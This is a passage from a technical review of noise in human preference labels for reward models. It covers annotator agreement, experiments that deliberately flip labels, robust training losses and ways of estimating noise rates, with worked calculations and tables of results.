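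Other evidence for careful guidelines concerns their clarity. Liu and colleagues report that reward models improve substantially on every benchmark when clear annotation protocols guide the preference data, though they also kept finding pairs that even trained annotators couldn't judge with confidence. Meta's claim is only about whether guidelines change, which is a separate question from how clear they are.

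Leaving poor guidelines unchanged can keep agreement low. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) revised its instructions over three rounds. Annotators labelled the kind of lazy thinking in passages from reviews of research papers, a task the researchers considered highly subjective. When a new group of PhD students labelled the same passages under each version, kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.36 and then to 0.48. The last revision added worked examples. Some of the gain may have come from the students getting used to the passages, but it is large enough that a company with agreement of 0.32 should think carefully before freezing its guidelines.

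No outside group appears to have tested Meta's explanation since the report came out, and a test would require access to labels on private conversations. Meta could make its own evidence much stronger by publishing when it edited each rule. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, requires every label to be traceable to the guideline version used, and every major rule change to have a date and a stated scope. With such a record, Meta could tell whether it added the emoji rule before or after December 29, and whether the fourth batch in its table was labeled under the same standard as the first three.

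## One annotator or three per pair: Meta's agreement experiment

Annotators disagree about engagingness even when the guidelines stay fixed, so a company has to decide how many people should judge each pair. Three labels cost three times as much as one. To see what the extra labels are worth, Nie and colleagues took preference pairs from user traffic and had three annotators judge each one independently. They then built three training sets from the labels:

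- unanimous pairs only
- all labels, so that a two-to-one split enters the data as two labels for one reply and one for the other
- one label per pair, drawn at random from the three

Meta trained two kinds of reward model on each set. The pointwise model scores each reply separately, and Meta uses its scores for reinforcement learning. The pairwise model reads both replies together and estimates which is better. Meta tested both models on held-out pairs, once using only unanimous pairs and once using one randomly chosen label per pair. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model agreed with the label.

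| Training data | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (not trained) | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All labels | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

On the unanimous test, the pointwise model scored 70.96% after training on single labels and 70.86% after training on unanimous pairs. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels can train a reward model effectively. They also conclude that testing requires several labels per pair, because training raised accuracy by about four points or more on the unanimous test but left it "nearly unchanged" on the single-label test.

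### How far to trust three identical labels

Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator misses it 25% of the time, independently of the others. All three agree when all are right or all are wrong:

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = 0.75^3 + 0.25^3 = 0.422 + 0.016 = 0.438$$

About 44% of pairs are then unanimous, and 0.016 / 0.438 = 3.6% of those have the wrong label. Keeping only the unanimous pairs therefore removes most of the errors, but it also discards more than half the data. Three people who guess will still agree on 25% of pairs, and those labels are random.

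The share of unanimous pairs doesn't show how many are unanimous by chance. Suppose annotators choose the better reply 95% of the time on 31% of pairs, and choose at random on the rest because the replies are equally good. About 44% of pairs would again be unanimous, but in roughly 40% of those the replies would be equally good. Even a perfect reward model would score only about 80% when tested on the unanimous pairs.

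Meta doesn't report how many pairs were unanimous, but the table allows a rough estimate. If both tests come from the same held-out pairs, the single-label test is a mixture of unanimous and split pairs. If the reward models also guess on split pairs, scoring 50% on them, the pointwise baseline's 59.01% implies that 54% of pairs were unanimous. The eight results in the table give estimates from 43% to 54%. If the models do somewhat better than guessing on split pairs, the true share is lower.

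Unanimous pairs are also easier, since annotators split more often over similar replies. Near-ties became more common as Llama 2 improved. If the same happens here, a high score on unanimous pairs will become less and less informative about the choices that remain.

When annotators' tastes differ, keeping only unanimous pairs also exaggerates the majority's preference. If 73% of annotators prefer the question about the free Monday, all three choose it 38.9% of the time and all three reject it 2.0% of the time, so it wins 95% of the unanimous results. Requiring three identical labels cubes the odds, which triples the score difference in a Bradley-Terry model from about 1 to about 3. This exaggeration doesn't show up in accuracy, but it could affect reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves.

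### Why the training results are hard to read

Clean labels may still have value despite the similar results, because the training sets differed in size. If 44% of pairs were unanimous, 1,000 pairs would give 440 labels for training on unanimous pairs only, 1,000 for training on one randomly chosen label per pair, and 3,000 for training on all three. The benefit of cleaner labels may have roughly offset the loss of the other pairs. Meta could separate the two effects by training another model on only 440 pairs with one randomly chosen label each.

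Nie and colleagues report neither the sizes of these sets nor error bars. If there were 1,000 unanimous test pairs and two reward models chose differently on 10% of them, the difference in accuracy would be uncertain by about two points either way. A model trained on unanimous data could then be up to two points more accurate than one trained on single labels without the experiment detecting it. Two points is half of what the pointwise model gained from training.

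Nie and colleagues don't explain why the "not trained" models scored 59% on single labels and 67% on unanimous pairs, when a reward model that had learned nothing about preferences should be right about half the time. Perhaps these baselines had already trained on Meta's earlier batches, and "not trained" means only that they hadn't seen the new pairs. If the other models started from the same point, much of their accuracy came from those earlier labels, and differences between the new training sets would be hard to see.

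Still, the table shows no sign that conflicting labels did serious damage. Training on all of them scored at most 0.8 points below the best alternative on the unanimous test. This is expected, because a Bradley-Terry model doesn't need unanimous labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) even trains such models on fractional labels that combine several annotators' choices.

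Nie and colleagues limit their conclusion to engagement quality and warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. NVIDIA's experience supports the warning, since removing contested labels improved its reward model on a benchmark where most replies were clearly right or wrong.

### The gain that went missing

By the formula for measured accuracy, a 25% noise rate should halve any gain, so a four-point gain on clean labels should appear as about two points. The unanimous test isn't perfectly clean, but it is clean enough for a rough check.

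| Reward model | Training data | Gain on unanimous test | Expected on single labels | Observed on single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Unanimous pairs | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Pointwise | All labels | 3.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Pointwise | One random label | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Pairwise | Unanimous pairs | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Pairwise | All labels | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Pairwise | One random label | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

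"Nearly unchanged" fairly describes the pointwise results but not the pairwise ones. All three pairwise models improved on single labels, and the one trained on all labels improved by almost exactly the expected amount.

Noise alone doesn't explain the pointwise results either, since it should shrink a gain without erasing it. If 44% of the single-label test consists of unanimous pairs, a four-point gain on those adds about 1.8 points to the whole test. To show no overall gain, the model trained on unanimous pairs must have lost about three points on the split ones. The model trained on all labels shows the same loss, so leaving split pairs out of training doesn't by itself explain it.

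Chance seems the more likely explanation. All three pointwise models share one test and one baseline, so if the baseline happened to score a point or two too high, all three gains would shrink. With 2,000 test pairs, and models that chose differently from the baseline on a fifth of them, each gain would be uncertain by about two points. The single-label test may have been too small, and a company could fix that by adding pairs.

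### More pairs or more annotators for testing

Meta's results suggest spending an annotation budget on more pairs for training and more annotators per pair for testing. Other projects already do this. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one random annotation per pair, to imitate ordinary data collection, and tests on the majority vote of four. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for systems that handle images as well as text, had three experts judge each long reply or pair of replies, at $250 an hour. For comparisons, it kept the majority's choice and dropped pairs where all three differed or the majority called a tie.

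However, according to Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* (2024), this advice is wrong about testing under fairly broad conditions. They ask how to allocate a fixed number of labels to find the better of two binary classifiers, and give reward modelling as an important example of this task. They prove that, with enough labels, collecting one label on each of many items works better than taking a majority vote on fewer items. They also checked nearly five billion smaller configurations numerically, and single labels consistently performed better.

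The reason is that a majority vote of three helps less than labeling three times as many pairs. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time. This raises the visible share of a gain from 50% to 69%, a factor of 1.375. Using the same number of labels on three times as many pairs reduces random error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

The same calculation also applies to Meta's unanimous test. The last column compares how much information 3,000 labels provide about which of two reward models is better, assuming the models disagree equally often in every test.

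| Use of 3,000 labels | Test pairs | Labels that are correct | Share of a gain that is visible | Relative information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per pair | 3,000 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 84% | 69% | 63% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 438 | 96% | 93% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, a unanimous test needs about twice as many labels as a single-label test to detect the same improvement. The unanimous test looked better in Meta's experiment partly because Meta compared tests built from the same pairs, without accounting for the extra annotators the unanimous test used.

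Meta's own figures are less favourable to single labels. At equal cost, the single-label test is the better choice if it shows at least 38% of the gain on the unanimous test. On average it showed 34% for the pairwise models and 9% for the pointwise ones. This is some evidence for paying for unanimous labels, but the averages come from six small gains of unknown precision.

Dorner and Hardt list exceptions where extra labels can be worthwhile: when a company wants to know a model's exact accuracy, when label errors favour the worse model, or when new items are expensive. Meta has millions of conversations to draw on, so static pairs cost little beyond the label. For interactive pairs, however, an annotator first has to hold the conversation, so showing it to two more people may be cheaper than creating two new conversations.

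Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same recommendation from real ratings of translation quality in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They simulated repeated studies by drawing on nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators. They got more consistent rankings of translation systems by rating each document once than by rating half as many documents twice. However, the raters were experts who marked specific errors, and Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may have different patterns of noise.

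Research on safety and offensiveness ratings has often reached the opposite conclusion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item are often too few, and that on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 can make results more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) also recommends more annotators per item.

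Much of the conflict arises because the researchers are answering different questions. Homan and colleagues treat the whole distribution of opinions as the truth, so a test has to measure how annotators split, while Dorner and Hardt only need to know which answer most annotators would give. In both studies that favour more annotators, the simulated models also give several responses per item, so increasing the number of responses per item makes the models' answers less noisy too. A pointwise reward model gets no such benefit because it gives a reply the same score every time.

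Pandita and colleagues' results also vary a good deal by dataset. When they measured plain accuracy, the smallest sufficient budget used 40 annotators per item for a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, but only one for a set of social media comments rated for toxicity. A company needs many annotators per pair to find out whether its reward model reproduces a 73-to-27 split, but it probably doesn't need them to find out which of two reward models more often picks the popular reply.

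When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the same people having rated all 20 toxicity comments in a batch, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A test set with one label per pair should therefore draw on many annotators. Otherwise one person's liking for responses that end with a question affects hundreds of labels, and adding more labels from that person won't average it out.

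Companies that pay for several labels per comparison should choose an odd number when annotators must prefer one response. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a set of comparisons in which two experts labeled each item, and they disagreed 50.1% of the time. The rule for breaking ties therefore decided the "majority" label on about half the items.

### More pairs or more annotators for training

Meta's experiment understates the case for single labels in training, because its random set used only one-third of the available labels and the rest were not used to label new pairs. If annotators have a weak preference for warmth, choosing the warmer reply 55% of the time, three labels on each of 1,000 pairs yield about 257 unanimous pairs. Of these, 65% favour warmth, which is 4.7 standard errors from an even split. Using the same 3,000 labels on 3,000 different pairs puts the preference 5.5 standard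 errors from an even split. One label on each of the original 1,000 pairs, as in Meta's random set, gives only 3.2.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) made the equal-cost comparison with language models, spending 12,000 labels either on 12,000 examples or on 4,000 examples with three labels each. According to Dorner and Hardt, it found that more examples worked better when the noise was realistic. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached a similar conclusion when examples are cheap and annotators' accuracy is above a threshold.

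Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to images of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became increasingly important as the noise rose. Their classifiers got worse once too many labels were wrong. Preference labels for engagingness are noisy enough that a company shouldn't assume its error rate is below such a threshold, although Meta's results suggest that Meta's was.

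Additional pairs also have to be useful. Liu and colleagues gained almost nothing when they added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to their initial set, whereas performance rose steadily when they added curated ones. Their human labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. At those prices, a company could have three annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs for $300 to $2,100 before placing a large order. Dorner and Hardt recommend a small pilot like this even to people who will later buy single labels, because it shows where annotators disagree while there is still time to change the instructions or the pool of annotators.

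## Labels flipped on purpose: how much noise a reward model tolerates

Nobody knows how many of Meta's labels were wrong, so its experiment can't show how much harm a given error rate does. To measure this, researchers add errors themselves. They swap the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of a preference dataset's pairs, train a reward model on the result, and test it on pairs they didn't alter. Repeating this at several rates shows how quickly performance falls as the error rate rises.

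The flips add to whatever noise the dataset already has. If a share $e_0$ of the labels was wrong to begin with and researchers flip a random share $f$, the total noise rate is

$$e = e_0 + f - 2e_0f$$

The last term is there because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 25% of labels were already wrong, a plausible figure for Anthropic's data, flipping 30% brings the total share of wrong labels to 40%.

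### Accuracy after random flips

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (labelled by a language model), PKU-SafeRLHF, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards. They concluded that performance hardly changed until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

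With 30% of the labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already scores 50%. For example, a reward model with a best accuracy of 70% is 20 points better than guessing. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it scores 66.5% and loses about a sixth of its advantage. The worst combination, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, kept 78.9%, which in this example would mean scoring 55.2% and losing about three-quarters of the advantage.

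Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 20% and 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each version. One was Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset from the group that later built Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary reward models.

| Training data | Test | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
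|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.05 | 66.47 | 59.99 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.60 | 67.26 | 62.60 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.76 | 70.19 | 66.53 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.85 | 69.41 | 60.60 |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the HH-RLHF model's RewardBench score by less than a point, but it lowered the Skywork model's score by 14 points. The 2024 figure of 30–40% is therefore not a safe limit for every dataset. The Skywork model's score also had more room to fall, since it started 34 points above guessing, compared with only 17 for the HH-RLHF model.

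### The chat model's win rate

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tested how preference noise affects the chat model, which a company cares about more than the reward model's accuracy. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chat model was a T5 with 770 million parameters, trained either to summarise Reddit posts or to answer requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

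To know the exact noise rate, the researchers treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as correct by definition. The chat model wrote eight replies to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. After training, they used the gold model to compare the chat model's new replies with those it had written before training. The win rate was the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the new reply.

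Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half its comparisons, but when trained on completely random labels, it did worse than before training.

Both these results and Shen and colleagues' show mild damage at low noise rates and much more at high ones, so they conflict less than the two papers' summaries suggest. One summary emphasises that accuracy held up until noise reached 30–40%, the other that ten points of noise could lower the win rate by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues also found mild damage to DPO when 20% of labels were flipped. Their chat model's score against reference replies, with ties counting half, fell from 86.0% to 83.5% for helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% for harmlessness.

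The effect of added noise on a real dataset depends on how noisy its labels already are. Estimates of the noise in Anthropic's labels run from about 25%, which is in the mild range, to 37%, where a little more noise could do serious damage.

### How flips shrink the gap between scores

There is also a mathematical reason why a chat model could suffer more than accuracy suggests. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers reply B, and someone flips labels at random at the rate $e$. B then wins if its label was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and got flipped:

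$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

As long as the flip rate $e$ is below 50%, the more popular reply stays more popular, but its lead shrinks. At $e$ = 0.25, a 90% preference becomes 70%. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns the log-odds of the preference as the difference between the two replies' scores, so that difference falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

| True preference | Score gap, no noise | Score gap, 25% flipped | Score gap, 40% flipped |
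|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.07 | 0.40 |

Accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher score, so with unlimited data random flips wouldn't lower it at all. Training a chat model also uses the size of the gap. Developers usually reward high scores but subtract a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The chat model that does best under this rule changes the odds of two replies like this:

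$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)} \times e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of writing a reply and $\pi$ is the trained model's. DPO aims at the same result. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used. When the trained model writes one of these two replies, it chooses B 98.8% of the time with a gap of 2.20 and 84.5% of the time with a gap of 0.85.

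A company could partly make up for this by lowering $\beta$ or multiplying all the scores by a constant, and some reinforcement learning methods already divide scores by their spread. But no single multiplier can correct every gap, because noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At 25% noise, a 60% preference keeps about half its gap, while a 99% preference keeps less than a quarter. A reply that nearly everyone prefers then looks only moderately better than one with a modest lead.

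The evidence supports part of this explanation. Shen and colleagues found that flipping more labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%, to some extent, in all their models and datasets. The probabilities also became better calibrated. On RewardBench, the average calibration error (the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency) of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The original model was overconfident, so some of the shift towards 50% was an improvement. Calibration alone is a poor goal, though, because a useless model that always predicts 50% can have no calibration error.

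The link from smaller gaps to a worse chat model remains untested. Shen and colleagues trained no chat models, and Gao and colleagues did not measure score gaps. When Gao and colleagues raised $\beta$, the chat model generally did not improve and sometimes got worse. This result is consistent with the link, because raising $\beta$ has the same effect as shrinking every gap, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

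Noise also makes each label less informative, and this simpler effect could produce the same pattern. For a close choice, a label with noise rate $e$ carries roughly $(1-2e)^2$ as much information as a clean one, so 100,000 labels are worth about 16,000 clean ones at 30% noise, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. Going from 100,000 labels to 16,000 may not matter much, since Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF reward models reached 95% of their full accuracy with 10–25% of the data. Going from 4,000 to almost none does matter, and this alone would make the win rate drop steeply above 40% noise.

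Having fewer useful labels can't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. With 30% of labels flipped, the HH-RLHF models kept only 79–93% of their accuracy, though a sixth of the data should have been enough to keep about 95%. The models may have memorised some of the wrong labels. To separate these effects, researchers could train reward models at several noise rates, rescale each one's scores to undo the shrinkage, and use each to train a chat model. If the chat models were equally good, shrinkage was the problem.

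### Smoothing and flipping suspect labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's and averaged the difference over the ten models. They called this average the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

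They then sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth:

- Models trained on the weakest 20% of preferences did worse than guessing on the validation set.
- Models trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing.
- The remaining 60% of pairs were useful, although the strongest tenth did not give the best model.

Wang and colleagues found that reward models learned well from the weakest 20% of labels once these were reversed, so the first remedy they propose is flipping suspect labels. This works best when the labels are mistakes. Suppose instead that 27% of annotators sincerely prefer the plain congratulation to the question about the free Monday. A reward model that has learned the majority's taste will give all their labels a negative strength. Flipping those labels makes the preference for the question unanimous, so training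 will push the two scores as far apart as possible. The remedy can therefore widen the gap well beyond what annotators actually feel, whereas random noise shrinks it.

A gentler option is label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. The loss for one pair becomes

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\ln P - \alpha \ln(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of the chosen reply and $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. With the ordinary loss, a reward model can always do a little better on a pair by moving the scores further apart. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20 and rises beyond it, so there is less reason to memorise a wrong label.

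But smoothing can't restore gaps that noise has shrunk. On average, it changes the target from $p$ to $\alpha + (1-2\alpha)p$, just as random flips at the rate $\alpha$ would. If noise has already turned a 90% preference into 70%, smoothing with $\alpha$ = 0.1 turns it into 66%. Smoothing shrinks the gap without the randomness of actual flips, which helps mainly against overfitting.

Wang and colleagues therefore combined smoothing or flipping with a margin, which trains the reward model to give a larger score gap to pairs with stronger preferences. They show most of the gains in charts, and which method did best depended on the labels used for testing. On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model and the one with only a margin did best, at least until they began to overfit. On labels from GPT-4, the corrected models were steadier and did better overall.

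Chat models trained with the corrected reward models changed more steadily during reinforcement learning. GPT-4-turbo also judged them clearly less harmful than the baseline, but helpfulness improved less. Harmful replies are easier to recognise than unhelpful ones, so errors in harmlessness labels may be easier to correct. Engagingness is probably more like helpfulness in this respect.

### Filters and robust losses

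Removing suspect pairs avoids having to decide their correct labels. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the gold reward model was confident. An 80% confidence threshold removed more than half the data but consistently improved the chat model when errors were more common on close pairs. It didn't help with uniformly random flips, because these were as common among confident pairs as among others. A 99% threshold removed too much data. A company can't copy this filter exactly, because the gold model defined the correct labels in the experiment.

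A company's own reward model has a different weakness as a filter, since it was trained on the noisy labels and may keep errors that match its own predictions. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by training two reward models together, a method they call collaborative reward modeling. Before each pass through the data, they sort the pairs from easy (large score gaps) to hard (small gaps). In each small group of pairs, each model selects the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to train on. They discard 20% of pairs, or 30% when they have flipped 40% of the labels.

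They compared this with three robust losses, which keep every pair but change how much it can influence the model. One, cDPO, is a form of label smoothing. Another, rDPO, tries to undo the noise by subtracting the loss on the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label}) - e\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}$$

If $e$ is the true noise rate, this loss equals the loss on clean labels on average, so unlike smoothing it restores the original gaps. However, it also increases random error. At $e$ = 0.4, the loss on the given label is multiplied by 3 and the loss on the opposite label by −2, so each wrong label has a large effect. The third method, ROPO, reduces the influence of pairs that look noisy. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the same five tests, in percent.

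| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 72.56 | 67.82 | 62.83 |
| cDPO | 72.55 | 69.92 | 61.90 |
| rDPO | 74.12 | 70.00 | 62.31 |
| ROPO | 73.17 | 69.66 | 57.72 |
| Collaborative reward modeling | 76.88 | 74.23 | 68.23 |

The three robust losses gained about two points with 20% of labels flipped, but at 40% they all did worse than the ordinary reward model. Collaborative training did best at every noise rate. Its largest reported gain is 9.94 points on RewardBench, for models trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped.

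Much of that gain seems to have little to do with finding flipped labels. On the same test, the method gained 11.1 points with no labels deliberately flipped. A single reward model trained on the pairs in order of difficulty, without filtering, gained about seven points at every noise rate. HH-RLHF's own noise could explain why filtering helps without added flips, but not why sorting helps so much. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs at 40% flips, the full method gained only 1.1 points.

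The collaborative model was somewhat better at finding flipped labels. Of the 40% of pairs on which it had the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. A company that only wants a list of labels to recheck could therefore start with the reward model it already has.

### Optimal transport and Bayesian reward models

Methods from 2026 look at more than one pair's loss. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with the reward model's predictions for similar replies. Optimal transport is a way of matching two sets at the lowest total cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, works as follows:

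1. A fixed language model turns every prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The reward model predicts a score for each reply.
3. For every label and every prediction, the method calculates a cost, which is high if the two replies differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree.
4. It finds the cheapest matching that covers only part of the data, for example 80% if it expects 20% noise.
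5. The reward model trains on the matched part, and the process repeats.

SelectiveRM tends to leave out labels that contradict the predictions for similar replies, because matching them carries a high penalty. With 20% of labels flipped, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best earlier method had already achieved most of this improvement, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062.

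Pan and colleagues also used these reward models to train chat models, for only 20 steps. The safety score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench and from 0.658 to 0.684 on DAN, two sets of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The gains are small, but they show a benefit beyond the reward model's own test.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model instead of selecting its data. The model scores a reply as a weighted sum of hidden factors, none of which can be negative, and learns a range of plausible values for each factor and weight. It starts from the assumption that most of these values are close to zero, so the labels have to provide evidence that a factor matters.

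This should make the model less likely to learn an accidental pattern from a few wrong labels. It seems less likely to help with a habit that many annotators share. If they often choose the reply that ends on a question, many labels will suggest that closing questions matter, so the model is unlikely to set that factor to zero.

### What a published noise rate measures

Several of these methods need an estimate of the noise rate, and published estimates vary greatly. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that looks for label errors. It takes a classifier's predictions for examples left out of its training and flags labels that conflict with high-confidence predictions. The estimate is the share of labels flagged.

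| Dataset | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The tenfold gap between the noise estimates for NVIDIA's and Anthropic's data may reflect the type of label rather than how careful the annotators were. The three datasets with low estimates have a rating for each reply, which Pan and colleagues converted to "high" or "low". The two with high estimates record only which of two replies won. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, so 321,600 samples is two per pair, and the classifier was apparently given one reply at a time and had to predict whether that reply had won against another that wasn't shown.

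That is often impossible even if every label is right. Suppose the better reply always wins, and each pair is drawn at random from all replies. A reply that is better than 60% of the others then wins 60% of its comparisons. The best possible classifier predicts "won" for every reply in the top half and "lost" for the rest, and it is wrong 25% of the time. If the two replies in a pair are similar in quality, its error rate rises towards 50%. Cleanlab counts only confident contradictions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with 38.97%, but they show that the estimate can be high even when no label is wrong.

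HelpSteer's 3.58% doesn't prove that its labels are accurate either. With 5% of its training labels flipped, SelectiveRM explained only 38% of the variation in the test labels. A model that predicts ratings this poorly will miss many errors. If NVIDIA's annotators shared a habit, such as giving confident replies high ratings, the classifier would learn it and wouldn't flag the resulting ratings.

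The vote among ten reward models compares whole pairs, so it is a better guide to HH-RLHF. When Wang and colleagues checked the vote against GPT-4 on validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Many labels in that last group are probably mistakes, but this is much less clear for the full quarter of pairs with negative strength. If annotators' tastes split 75 to 25 on every pair, a perfect reward model would contradict a quarter of the labels with no annotator making a mistake.

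Researchers disagree about whether the reward model or the annotator is wrong when the two differ. Gao and colleagues list noise rates of 35.5–36.8% for the reward models in Llama 2. These are the rates at which Meta's reward models disagreed with its annotators, and Gao and colleagues count the disagreements as the models' errors. Cleanlab would count the same kind of disagreement as an annotator's error. Zhang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, among others, for the claim that 20–40% of pairs in open datasets may be corrupted.

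A company can check the flagged labels by asking new annotators to judge a few hundred of the pairs without seeing the old labels. If the old labels were mistakes, hardly any of the new annotators should choose the same reply. If about a quarter of them do, the old label probably reflects a minority taste, and the company shouldn't correct it.

### Errors that cluster or share a direction

Uniform flips are convenient because they affect every kind of pair equally, but real errors are more common when two replies are hard to tell apart. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 10% noise, and half are ambiguous, with 40%, so the average is 25%. By the formula for information, it takes about 25 noisy labels to give as much information as one clean label on the ambiguous pairs, and fewer than two on the clear pairs. If the noise were a uniform 25%, it would take four on every pair.

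On a benchmark of clear cases, this reward model would therefore score higher than one trained on labels with uniform noise, even though it has learned almost nothing about the subtle choices that become more common as chat models improve.

The experiments only partly confirm that clustered noise is worse. Gao and colleagues tried two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs, and both did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same overall rate. This may be because a wrong label on a nearly tied pair teaches the model only a small mistake. Their test, whether the chat model beats its earlier self, is also fairly coarse. Zhang and colleagues found more damage when they trained reward models only on ambiguous pairs, which they identified by unstable losses and near-random predictions. The resulting chat model won 25.3% of its helpfulness comparisons and lost 47.4%. With the same number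 of reliable pairs, it won 40.7% and lost 21.6%. Even training on pairs whose labels the reward model consistently contradicted gave better results than training on ambiguous ones, with 20.3% won and 30.0% lost.

A shared bias is more dangerous than random noise because it can reverse a preference that random noise would only weaken, as in the earlier example of exhausted annotators. Suppose careful annotators choose the plain congratulation 60% of the time, but a quarter of all labels come from people who always pick the reply that ends on a question. The congratulation then wins 45% of the time, although only 15% of the labels have changed. If the same share of labels had been flipped at random, it would still have won 57% of the time.

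Filters can make this worse. The reward model learns to score responses that end with a question higher, so the careful labels disagree with its predictions and a filter removes them first. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern.

None of these experiments used labels for engagingness, where annotators seem especially likely to share habits. A company could test how such a habit would affect its own models by simulating one. It would take pairs in which only one reply ends with a question, change 15% of their labels to favour that reply, and train a reward model and a chat model on the result. It would then train a second chat model the same way, but with the same number of labels flipped at random, and compare how often the two chat models end their replies with a question.

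## Why annotators disagree: MultiPref and HelpSteer2

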